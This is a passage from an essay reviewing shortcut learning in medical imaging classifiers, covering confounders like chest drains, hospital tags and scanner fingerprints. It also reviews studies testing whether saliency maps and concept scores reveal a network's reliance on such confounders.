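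Pedersen and colleagues cite the classifiers' confidence as evidence of a shortcut, because it differed between images with and without drains from the thirteenth of the encoder's 16 blocks onwards. Earlier work with artificial red squares had found a similar late rise. However, Pedersen and colleagues measured confidence as distance from a probability of 0.5, which does not show whether drains raised or lowered healthy patients' scores. Kina and Petersen provide stronger evidence. Their classifiers, built on two other medical encoders, did poorly on misaligned images before recalibration, so pretraining on medical images has not removed the problem.

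### Positives and negatives from different sources

In the most extreme mix, all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another. Every difference between the sources then matches the label perfectly, so the confounded share is 100% and exclusivity is complete.

Several early COVID-19 classifiers had training sets like this. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced the design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The positives were 408 radiographs that others had collected from scientific publications and websites, and the negatives came from the NIH collection. They also built a second dataset in which both classes came from the Valencia region of Spain, although from different collections and periods.

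Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it, but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from their own dataset but badly on others, so taking both classes from one region did not prevent the problem. When DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations, they found the same problem in simpler models and in networks tested only on COVID-19 cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

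They then ran insertion tests on the markers that radiographers use to show left and right. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative image raised the log-odds of COVID-19 in the negative image by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered the log-odds in the positive image by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the positives, raised the log-odds by 6.57. These tests used very few images, but the effects are too large to dismiss.

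Murali and colleagues rebuilt the first COVID-19 dataset and made another with milder confounding, in which 90% of the pneumonia images came from CheXpert and 90% of the healthy images from MIMIC-CXR. On both datasets, the network reached many of its predictions within its first four layers. COVID-19 and pneumonia are hard for radiologists to recognise, so such early predictions suggest that the network was using something much easier to detect than signs of disease in the lungs.

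#### Why an external test can miss the shortcut

Testing on another hospital's images is the usual safeguard, and it did expose the COVID-19 networks' reliance on shortcuts. But it only works if the confounder stops predicting the label in the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays through the chest (front to back or back to front) about as reliably in new hospitals as in familiar ones. If men are more likely to test positive in both places, a network that relies on sex will keep some of its accuracy without detecting any disease. Patient positioning also differed between positives and negatives in a similar way in both datasets.

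DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They measured the half of that performance that was lost on external images. For the other half, they show that shared confounders were available and that the networks used at least one of them, but they don't show how much each contributed.

### Hospitals and scanners

A weaker version of the same problem arises when hospitals contribute both classes, but in different proportions. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 radiographs from three US hospital systems. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana, so the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at the NIH. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital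 alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Networks trained at a single hospital scored about the same on that hospital's images (0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH), so almost all of the apparent gain from pooling came from telling the hospitals apart. Pooling may have helped somewhat, since the pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, where the single-hospital networks scored 0.756 and 0.725.

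To isolate the effect of the mix, Zech and colleagues made five datasets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the rate at each hospital changed:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Odds ratio | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 110 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 9.8 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 1 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
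| 1% / 9% | 9.8 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 110 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they had trained on. Their scores in Indiana were lower with every unbalanced mix than with the balanced one, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlapped. The gap between the two right-hand columns widened much more clearly than the Indiana scores fell.

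Removing the corner markers would not have hidden which hospital an image came from. A separate network identified the hospital for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. When Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or file compression could leave such widespread traces.

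#### Scanners within one hospital

Using data from a single hospital does not solve the problem. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip radiographs from one hospital, about 3% of which showed a fracture. The classifiers detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. They also identified the scanner model almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and predicted whether a doctor had marked the scan as a priority with an AUROC of 0.79.

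Badgeley and colleagues then tested the classifier on patients without fractures who were matched more and more closely to the patients with fractures. AUROC was 0.76 after matching for age and sex, and 0.67 after also matching for weight relative to height, pain and recent falls. When they also matched hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, AUROC fell to 0.52, no better than chance. The fractures were still in the images, so the classifier had apparently learned almost nothing about fractures.

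In the same test, the AUROC of another hip-fracture network, built by Gale and colleagues, stayed at 0.99. Fewer variables were available for matching, but the contrast fits the earlier calculation for weak and strong core evidence, since information about the scanner adds little when a network already detects nearly every fracture.

The images in PadChest, the Spanish collection that supplied negatives for the COVID-19 study, come from two makes of scanner, and the make is a stronger confounder for some labels than for others. In the training images that Pedersen and colleagues used, enlarged hearts were about equally common on both makes (odds ratio 1.1), but pneumothorax was far more common on Philips scanners (odds ratio 7.6). For enlarged hearts, the classifier's overall AUROC was 0.905, between its scores on the two makes (0.893 and 0.917). For pneumothorax, its overall AUROC was 0.875,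 higher than its score on either make (0.801 and 0.852).

Zech and colleagues saw the same pattern when they pooled data from different hospitals. The figures imply that the classifier scored a Philips image with a pneumothorax above a healthy Philips image 80% of the time, but above a healthy image from the other scanner at least 94% of the time. This suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, because the test set had only 82 pneumothoraces, four of them from the other scanner, and the two scanners may have served different kinds of patients.

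#### Two devices of the same model

Even machines of the same model can leave different traces in their images. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. They had calf images of 295 people, about half with narrowed leg arteries, from two devices of the same model. Broken sensors and electrical noise left a recognisable pattern in each device's images. After the researchers corrected the visible artefacts, a network could still tell the devices apart with an AUROC of 1.0. Using all the recorded wavelengths, it scored 0.98 on patches covering about 1% of the image.

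They then trained disease classifiers on sets with different correlations between device and disease. Bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25 and grew steadily as the correlation increased. With equal numbers of patients and devices, 0.25 means that 62.5% of one class and 37.5% of the other come from the same device, a mix that few people would notice. At a correlation of 1, the classifiers' predictions depended entirely on the device. Such a mild imbalance was probably enough to cause bias because the disease was hard to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.77, and the device was easy to detect. The two devices were different versions of the same model, so the fingerprints may be less distinct between identical machines.

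### How clinical practice creates the mix

These confounders can arise even when researchers are careful. Drains appear in images of pneumothorax because doctors use them to treat it. Skin markings can also become confounders if doctors draw them to mark the lesions that worry them. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite a study by Winkler and colleagues, which found that adding such markings to a photograph could reverse a skin-cancer classifier's answer.

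The choice of machine also depends on how ill the patient is. Most of the Mount Sinai radiographs came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Within Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable scans from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% from the emergency department. The two departments used different manufacturers' scanners, and a network could tell their images apart without error. Zech and colleagues learned why only when they inspected the images manually and saw that the emergency department's files had inverted colours.

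Labelling can add to such differences. Mount Sinai's labels counted a radiograph as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser rule than the one used for the other hospitals. Part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% therefore comes from different definitions of pneumonia.

Timing can create a confounder even when all the scans come from one machine. Bender and colleagues point out that if a research team scans its patients first and then recruits healthy volunteers, any sensor ageing, repair or software update in between will correlate with the diagnosis. Recruiting both groups in parallel avoids this.

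### Are some shortcuts legitimate evidence?

Some of these cues, such as the style of a left-right marker or the noise of a particular device, are artefacts connected to the patient's health only through the way the data was collected, and few people would defend a classifier that relies on them. Other cues carry real information about the patient, since a portable scanner suggests someone too ill to be moved and a priority order suggests a worried doctor.

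One can therefore argue that a classifier should use these cues. Doctors also take context into account. In the hip-fracture data, hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 from the image. Combining the image with all the patient and hospital variables gave 0.91. Zech and colleagues accept that cues reflecting common medical practice may even work in new hospitals. If the goal is to rank patients by risk, ignoring such cues makes the ranking worse.

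They reply that a classifier can generalise well and still have little clinical use. In archived images, a chest drain is strong evidence of a pneumothorax, but doctors insert it only after making the diagnosis. Emergency department patients with a new pneumothorax do not have a drain yet, so a classifier that relies on drains is more likely to miss them. This reply seems decisive for drains but weaker for portable scanners, because the choice of scanner comes before the diagnosis and reflects the patient's condition.

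Even then, the doctor usually knows about the scanner already and may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a fracture before anyone considers a recent fall, and the fall triples the odds, raising the chance to 25%. If a classifier has picked up signs of the fall from the way the image was taken, its output already includes this increase. A doctor who knows about the fall and triples the odds again arrives at 50%.

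Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image classifier's output with the other variables as if they were independent. The AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a single model trained on the images and the other variables together. That loss is small, but AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it can stay high even when the predicted probabilities are much too high.

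The dispute is therefore partly about where contextual information should enter the diagnostic process. If a doctor or a separate model uses it explicitly, its contribution is visible and can be adjusted when hospital practice changes. Graf and colleagues used drains this way when they searched 20,000 chest X-ray studies for pneumothoraces that the written reports had missed. They used a separate drain detector to exclude patients with drains, because those patients' doctors already knew that something was wrong. The system flagged 62 studies, and a radiologist confirmed a missed pneumothorax in nine.

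## How do saliency maps change as the confounded share rises?

A drain detector only helps developers who already suspect that drains are the problem. Saliency maps seem to avoid this limitation because they score every region of an image, suspected or not. If the maps are accurate, they should give a confounder more weight as a network relies on it more. Researchers have tested this by training networks on different mixes of images and comparing their maps. Some attribution methods track a network's reliance fairly well for some confounders, while others highlight the confounder about equally whether or not the network uses it.

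### How attribution methods compute a map

Suppose a network scores a chest radiograph for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and the radiograph has a hospital tag in the corner. Attribution methods differ in how they calculate the tag's share of the score.

An input-gradient map shows how fast the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel. These maps are noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients, another variant, averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by its difference from the blank.

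Guided backpropagation uses the same backward pass but discards negative signals at each unit, keeping only the paths that raise the score. Its maps are sharper and show object outlines clearly.

Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, in which each channel records where a learned pattern appears. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the score with respect to that channel, adds the weighted channels together and keeps the positive values. In a standard ResNet, an image 224 pixels wide gives a grid of only 7 × 7 cells at this layer, so each cell stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Enlarging this grid to the image's size produces a smooth, blurry map.

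LIME divides the image into segments and makes many copies with random segments hidden. It runs the network on the copies and fits a linear model that predicts the network's score from which segments were visible. Each segment's coefficient is its weight in the map.

SHAP also hides parts of the image, but it calculates the weights with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Suppose the network's probability of cardiomegaly is 50% with both heart and tag hidden, 70% with only the heart visible, 95% with only the tag visible and 97% with both. Revealing the tag first adds 45 percentage points, and revealing it second adds 27, so the tag's value is the average, 36. The heart's value, calculated the same way, is 11. The two values add up to the full gain of 47 points. Trying every order for thousands of pixels would take too long,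 so the software groups pixels into regions and estimates the averages.

### What a faithful map should do

A saliency map is faithful if the weight it gives each region matches that region's effect on the network's output. A faithful map should give no weight to a confounder that the network does not use. As the network relies more on a confounder, the map should give it more weight in images that contain it.

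However, the weight should not grow in proportion to the confounded share. By the same calculation as for the dog patch, adding a tag that never appears in negatives changes an ideal classifier's log-odds by 0 when none of the 5,000 positives has the tag, 7.8 when 20% do, 9.2 at 50%, 10.6 at 80% and 18.4 at 100%. A faithful map should therefore change a lot between 0% and 20% and much less between 20% and 80%.

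The confounded share also limits how many maps can show the confounder. If 20% of the positives have a tag, a developer who looks at maps for ten random positives has an 11% chance of seeing none with a tag. At a share of 1%, the chance is 90%. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses this by combining the maps of many images. On datasets including a synthetic one made from ImageNet, the combined results revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images.

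### Five confounded shares in chest radiographs

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, ran the most direct test of how saliency maps respond to the confounded share. They trained classifiers to detect cardiomegaly in CheXpert radiographs and added an artificial confounder to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positives. They never added it to the negatives, so every image with the confounder was positive. They tested three confounders, each modelled on a real artefact: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanting occlusion across the lower part of the image. The test images had the confounder in the same proportion as the training images, as in an ordinary held-out test.

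Five of the six attribution methods explained a standard ResNet-50: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates a version of the image that the network would classify differently and shows what changed. The sixth, Attri-Net, is a classifier that produces a map for each disease and then predicts the disease from that map using logistic regression, so the map is part of the calculation rather than an estimate made afterwards.

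Sun and colleagues used two scores for the maps. The first, confounder sensitivity, is the proportion of the confounder's pixels that rank in the top 10% of the image's pixels by weight. If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in that top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.75. Ideally, the score would be 0 when no training image has the confounder and would rise with the share of training images that do. Weight on other regions does not lower the score, because the network may be using those regions too.

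The other metric is the normalised cross-correlation between two saliency maps of the same image, one made with the confounder present and one with it absent. It is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and about 0 if their patterns are unrelated. A confounder that changes the prediction should also change the map, so the correlation should be high when the confounded share is 0% and fall as the share rises.

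#### The results

The AUROC of both classifiers rose consistently with the confounded share for all three confounders, and almost reached 1 when every positive was confounded. A developer would probably be pleased by a small rise in AUROC and might not suspect a confounder. If a classifier ranks every confounded positive above every negative and has an AUROC of A on the rest, its overall AUROC is p + (1 − p)A, where p is the confounded share. If A is 0.85, the overall AUROC is 0.88 at a share of 20%, 0.93 at 50% and 0.97 at 80%.

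SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on both metrics. SHAP did poorly on the bright lines but extremely well on tags. Sun and colleagues suggest that it did well on tags because it scores whole regions, and one region can easily cover a small tag completely. Attri-Net had the most balanced results, and only its maps showed the lines in a way a person could interpret.

The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation had similar confounder sensitivity at 0% and at higher shares, so a developer could not have used it to distinguish a network that relied on the confounder from one trained without it.

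SHAP tended to highlight only the confounder, while Attri-Net also highlighted signs of cardiomegaly. Both explanations may be accurate, because they describe different classifiers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Attri-Net would explain a ResNet-50 better than SHAP does. A developer who wants Attri-Net's maps has to replace the existing classifier with Attri-Net. Sun also helped develop Attri-Net, so an independent comparison would be valuable. *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (2023), which introduced Attri-Net, reports classification performance comparable to the best existing models on three chest radiograph collections. A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), found that the model's summary explanations for whole classes also identified artificial shortcuts.

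#### How far the scores can be trusted

Both metrics use at most 100 images, and only those on which adding or removing the confounder flips the prediction, so the confounder mattered in every scored image. At a confounded share of 0%, these are images on which an unfamiliar mark flipped the prediction, presumably because the network was already undecided. A correct saliency map gives the mark some weight in these images, so the ideal score at 0% is not exactly 0.

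At a share of 80%, the confounder can probably flip predictions on much clearer images, so the scored images are likely to differ between shares. Part of any change in the scores may therefore come from the choice of images.

On confounder sensitivity, a map of random weights would score about 0.1 on average, and no map could score above 0.5 for a confounder that covered 20% of the image. The measure also depends only on the ranking of pixels, so a tag with a very small effect can reach the top 10% if the rest of the image has even less effect. That weakens the evidence against guided backpropagation, although earlier experiments found the same fault.

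Some results at 100% are missing because no image met the rule, so the study provides little evidence about maps at the share where reliance on the confounder should be greatest. The lack of qualifying images is odd, since a classifier that relies almost entirely on a confounder should have the predictions that are easiest to flip. The classifier may have ranked the images almost perfectly but given them scores on the same side of the decision threshold.

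### Captions, pasted dogs and watermarked birds

Earlier experiments had varied the link between confounder and label in ordinary photographs. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), for example, used pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each. At a noise level of 0%, every cab had the word "cab" below it. At 30%, a random word replaced the correct caption on 30% of the pictures. The researchers trained four networks at different noise levels and tested them on pictures without captions to measure how much they actually relied on the captions.

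For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, even when the captions in training were always correct. For cucumbers, networks trained with noisier captions were more accurate when tested without captions, which suggests that networks trained with more reliable captions relied on them more.

The researchers then showed maps from the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise to 50 people recruited online. Each person saw integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps from one network and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The maps led people to the right answer only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map led to the right answer, the other did not.

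This experiment tested the maps and their readers together, so it cannot show whether an error came from the map or from the reader. Lettering has sharp edges and may draw a reader's attention even if its total weight in the map is small. Still, developers who inspect maps for shortcuts face the same difficulty.

The paper proposes an alternative, TCAV, which produces a score instead of a map. It finds the direction in a layer's activations that separates images of a concept, such as captions, from other images. It then counts how many pictures of a class would get a higher class score if their activations moved slightly in that direction. TCAV's scores closely matched how much the networks actually relied on each concept. In a similar experiment, *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which adds maps to TCAV, correctly indicated the more important feature 98.33% of the time, compared with 71.67% for Grad-CAM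 and 65.83% for integrated gradients.

#### Dogs in one to ten kinds of scene

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, varied the confounder's exclusivity instead of its share. They pasted dogs into photographs of ten kinds of scene. Every bamboo forest had a dog, but the number of scene types with dogs ranged from one (complete exclusivity) to all ten (none). Yang and Kim trained a ResNet-50 on each version and tested it on bamboo forests with and without the dog:

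| Scene types with dogs | Accuracy with dog | Accuracy without dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 78% |
| 2 | 98% | 77% |
| 3 | 96% | 81% |
| 4 | 95% | 75% |
| 5 | 96% | 78% |
| 6 | 95% | 81% |
| 7 | 92% | 93% |
| 8 | 93% | 93% |
| 9 | 92% | 93% |
| 10 | 95% | 93% |

Yang and Kim describe a general decline in the dog's importance, but the figures look more like a step. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in up to six scene types, and by almost nothing when they appeared in seven or more. The long plateau makes some sense because every bamboo forest in training had a dog, so a missing dog was evidence against "bamboo forest" as long as some other scene type had no dogs.

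Each map's score was the average weight of the dog's pixels minus the same average for the network trained with dogs in every scene type. For Grad-CAM, this difference closely followed the loss of accuracy, and TCAV's scores followed it slightly better. The other methods' scores changed much less. Guided backpropagation's hardly changed at all, and its maps showed the dog's outline at every confounded share. Since the loss of accuracy had only about two levels, Grad-CAM's close match mainly shows that it can distinguish heavy reliance on the dog from almost none.

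Yang and Kim also tested whether saliency maps highlight irrelevant objects. They trained a network to recognise scenes, with each kind of object appearing equally often in every kind of scene, so the objects didn't help identify the scene. Removing the object made the network more confident in 86.7% of the images it classified correctly, so a saliency map should give the object less weight than the scenery behind it. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did this most often.

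Another test used a pasted dog whose pixels had been adjusted so that adding it barely changed the network's output. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients still gave the dog's area much more weight than before the dog was added in over 80% of the images. Plain gradients therefore rarely highlighted a dog that barely affected the output, but they also responded only weakly when the network did rely on a feature.

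Grad-CAM worked here but did poorly on radiographs, probably because the confounders differed in size. The dogs were between a third and half the size of the scene, large enough to locate on Grad-CAM's coarse grid, while a vertical line on a radiograph may be narrower than a single grid cell.

#### Varying the core feature

A network can also treat the absence of a mark as evidence, and a saliency map is then correct to highlight the spot where the mark would have been. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) criticises Yang and Kim's benchmark and others for overlooking this. In its own experiments, the mark appeared in only one class, and what varied was how informative the core feature was about the label.

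The researchers took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability r and swapped it otherwise. They then altered every image whose final label was positive, for example by adding a watermark. At r = 1, the species determines the label. At r = 0.5, the species provides no information about the label, so a network with near-perfect accuracy must be using the alteration.

If the alteration alone is enough for perfect accuracy, the Shapley value gives a minimum for how much weight it should get. Revealing the alteration first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. Revealing it after the bird raises accuracy from at most r to 1. The average gain is therefore at least (1.5 − r)/2, which is a share of at least 1.5 − r of the total gain of 0.5. This minimum is 100% at r = 0.5, 70% at r = 0.8 and 50% at r = 1.

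The researchers compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. For watermarks, SHAP's weight on the altered area fell clearly as r rose, as it should, and plain gradients also followed the predicted range on images that had the watermark. Neither trend appeared when the alteration was blur, noise or a change in brightness or hue. At r = 0.5, nearly all the weight should be on the altered area, but SHAP put an average of 69% there when the area covered 40% of the image.

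The weight that SHAP gave to watermarks also rose steadily as a network's accuracy improved during training, while the trend was weak or noisy for the other methods and alterations. These results agree with the later radiograph study, in which SHAP did best on the small hospital tag. However, SHAP gave larger watermarks more weight than smaller ones even when networks had to rely on both, so the weights of different marks are hard to compare.

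### Newer graded studies

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compared saliency maps across a whole test set. Their confounder was a person's sex, which has no single location in an image and is not always visible to people. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA faces, fluid around the lung in CheXpert radiographs and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. For the faces and radiographs, they raised the misaligned share of the training images from 0.5% to 40%.

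For each network, they made Grad-CAM maps of the test images, divided the maps into regions and ranked these by weight. They did the same for a network trained on a balanced set and for one trained to predict sex. They then calculated the partial correlation between each network's ranking and the sex-predicting network's, controlling for the balanced network's ranking. At a misaligned share of 0.5%, the partial correlation for a ResNet-50 was 0.96 for faces and 0.91 for radiographs. As the misaligned share rose, worst-group accuracy improved and the correlation fell, towards zero for radiographs and below zero for faces.

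Achara and colleagues read the negative values as a sign that the confounder occupies specific parts of the face. That interpretation may be too strong, because a correlation doesn't reflect the size of the differences it compares. When a network's ranking nearly matches the balanced network's, the remaining differences are small, and a strong correlation between them may have little practical importance. The method also needs labels for the confounder and enough misaligned images to train the balanced network, so it is better for testing a suspected confounder than for finding an unknown one.

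Maps of individual images may change much less with the training mix. Clark and colleagues used five attribution methods to compare the confounded and balanced networks from their cat and dog experiment. For each method, the difference in training explained at most 3% of the variation in the watermark's relative weight.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks on a skin-cancer dataset, adding an artificial microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. Their method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. As more of the melanoma images contained the lens, its share of the total importance in the final output rose from about 0% to 43%. The patch's weight also rose in the maps of training images in *Training Feature Attribution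 for Vision Models*.

Rane and colleagues then audited the network that had never seen the lens, using test sets in which the lens was increasingly common among melanomas. The lens scored less than 1% with ICON in the last two layers. It scored up to 12% with a linear probe, which tests whether a simple classifier can detect the lens from the activations, and this score rose with the correlation in the test set. Scores based on concept directions like TCAV's were also too high. Achara and colleagues had found a similar weakness in probes. A probe identified gender with an AUROC of 0.98 from the most confounded face network and 0.97 from the balanced one, so a network can encode a confounder without relying on it much.

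If saliency maps closely followed a network's reliance on the confounder, training the network to produce better maps should also reduce that reliance. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested this with small pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds. The confounder was a coloured patch, the type of background or a tint over the whole image, and it matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. Under ordinary training, accuracy on images with randomly assigned confounders fell as this share rose.

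Dembinsky and colleagues then penalised networks for map weight outside the clothing, or rewarded maps that matched its outline. This raised the average share of map weight on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but improved accuracy with random confounders by at most 1.6 points. Accuracy improved by up to 4.8 points when they also trained the networks on images of the clothing alone. One possible reason for the difference is that the penalties and rewards mostly used input gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes. A network can become insensitive to slight changes in a patch and still respond strongly when the whole patch appears.

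## When do saliency maps miss a shortcut or suggest one that is not there?

Saliency maps can mislead a developer by looking normal when the network relies on a confounder, or by highlighting a mark that the network ignores. Both errors have several causes, some of which would remain even with a perfect attribution method.

### The confounder is missing from the image

The network that had learned to recognise sheep by a red square often labelled sheep without the square as cows. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* includes a Grad-CAM map of one such error. The map mainly highlights the sheep, so a reader might conclude that the network relied on the animal's features and misclassified them as a cow's, when the missing square actually caused the error.

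Bacha and George argue that any method that examines only the test image will miss a confounder absent from it. That seems too strong. If the confounder is a red square, for example, a correct map could highlight the empty corner where the square would have been. Grad-CAM is poorly suited to this because a channel that detects red squares is inactive where there is no square. But even a better map would only highlight what is in that corner, such as a patch of grass, and the reader would have to guess what was missing.

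Training feature attribution makes a map of a training image instead. It calculates how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on the misclassified test image, and does the same for each training image. A training step on one image also reduces the error on the other if the two changes point in similar directions, and increases it if they point in opposite directions. Each training image's score is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which ranges from −1 to 1. The method then calculates how much this score would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly, and averages the result over noisy copies of the image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their maps highlighted the square.

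Bacha and George checked these maps on CIFAR-10. For each of 50 test images, they picked the 20 most helpful images from a pool that the network had not trained on. They kept the top-scoring 20% of pixels in each helpful image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network on the result for one step. The error measure on the test image fell by 0.08 on average, but rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20%. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when they kept 70%. The maps therefore pick out pixels that matter for a single training step, but retraining the network without those pixels would be a stronger test.

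### The user does not know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people detect a confounder they don't already suspect in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to sort hand radiographs into five age groups, knee radiographs into five grades of arthritis, and dog photographs into ten breeds. In each task, they added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to images of one class. They called a network reliant on a confounder if adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes switched more than 85% of its predictions to the confounded class. They called a network clean if this figure was below 10% for every class and confounder.

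They scored the similarity of two maps on a scale where identical maps get 1 and two unrelated photographs get almost 0. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The "ideal map" in the table gives weight only to the confounder:

| Comparison (hand radiographs) | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
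| Reliant network on tagged images, with ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network on tagged images, with ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant with clean network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Reliant network on blurred images, with ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

If the network relies on the tag, a user who suspects the tag and looks at a tagged image will usually find it highlighted. But the tag also stands out in the clean network's maps, so seeing it highlighted is poor evidence that the network uses it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients were even closer to the ideal map for the clean network (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71).

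Guided backpropagation scored highest for both networks on tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that maps of this type do not depend on the weights in a network's higher layers. If so, they can hardly reflect what those layers have learned, which would explain why guided backpropagation also failed to track reliance in the experiments with graded confounders.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that someone who sees only untagged images would get no warning of the shortcut from the maps. Their score for guided backpropagation supports this. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers' scale classes as weak similarity, so the maps of the two networks did differ. Random variation between networks could explain that difference, and comparing two clean networks with different random starts would show how much variation to expect. In practice, a developer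 with one network has no clean version to compare it with.

#### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticise these similarity scores. They compared pure noise with constructed perfect maps, which put all their weight on a planted stripe or its usual location when the network relied on it. On images without the stripe, maps from networks that relied on the stripe and maps from clean networks had a similarity of 0.991 when the maps were perfect and 0.996 when they were noise, so the score barely distinguishes perfect maps from noise.

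In a direct test, researchers used small pictures of simple shapes to train 100 networks that relied on a planted mark and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single integrated-gradients map whether a network relied on the mark. On maps from new networks, this classifier was right 80% of the time when the mark was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture. Using lists of influential training images instead of maps gave higher accuracy, from 80% to 89%.

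Even when the maps came from pictures of the confounded class without the mark, the classifier correctly judged whether a network relied on the mark 84% to 90% of the time. This is further evidence against the claim that such maps cannot reveal the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain information about shortcuts that people cannot see. However, their classifier had learned from 140 networks labeled by whether they relied on that mark, and a developer looking for an unknown confounder has no such labels.

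#### Concepts, training images and human judgement

The same problem affects TCAV, because the user has to choose which concepts to test. Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, and raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for reliant and clean networks were too similar to tell apart. They also considered a version that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it put the tag in its own segment in only 25% of the images they tried.

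Ranking training images by their influence has a similar limitation, according to Adebayo and colleagues, because the user has to start from a test image that contains the confounder. The sheep experiment is a counterexample, since starting from a sheep without the square turned up training sheep with it. This is probably in part because the training sheep carried the square, so a search that returned sheep would reveal it. If only 1% had carried it, the search might well have returned sheep without it.

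Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible confounders. Without explanations, the median rating of the reliant network was 4, with or without a warning. SmoothGrad maps lowered it to 3. TCAV lowered it to 3 without a warning and to 2 with one, the only median rating that amounted to rejection.

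By that standard the maps failed. They do seem to have helped people's judgement somewhat, since those who had SmoothGrad maps and no warning gave the clean network a median rating of 4 and the reliant network a 3. But a rating one point lower would not stop a hospital from using the reliant network.

### The map highlights whatever stands out

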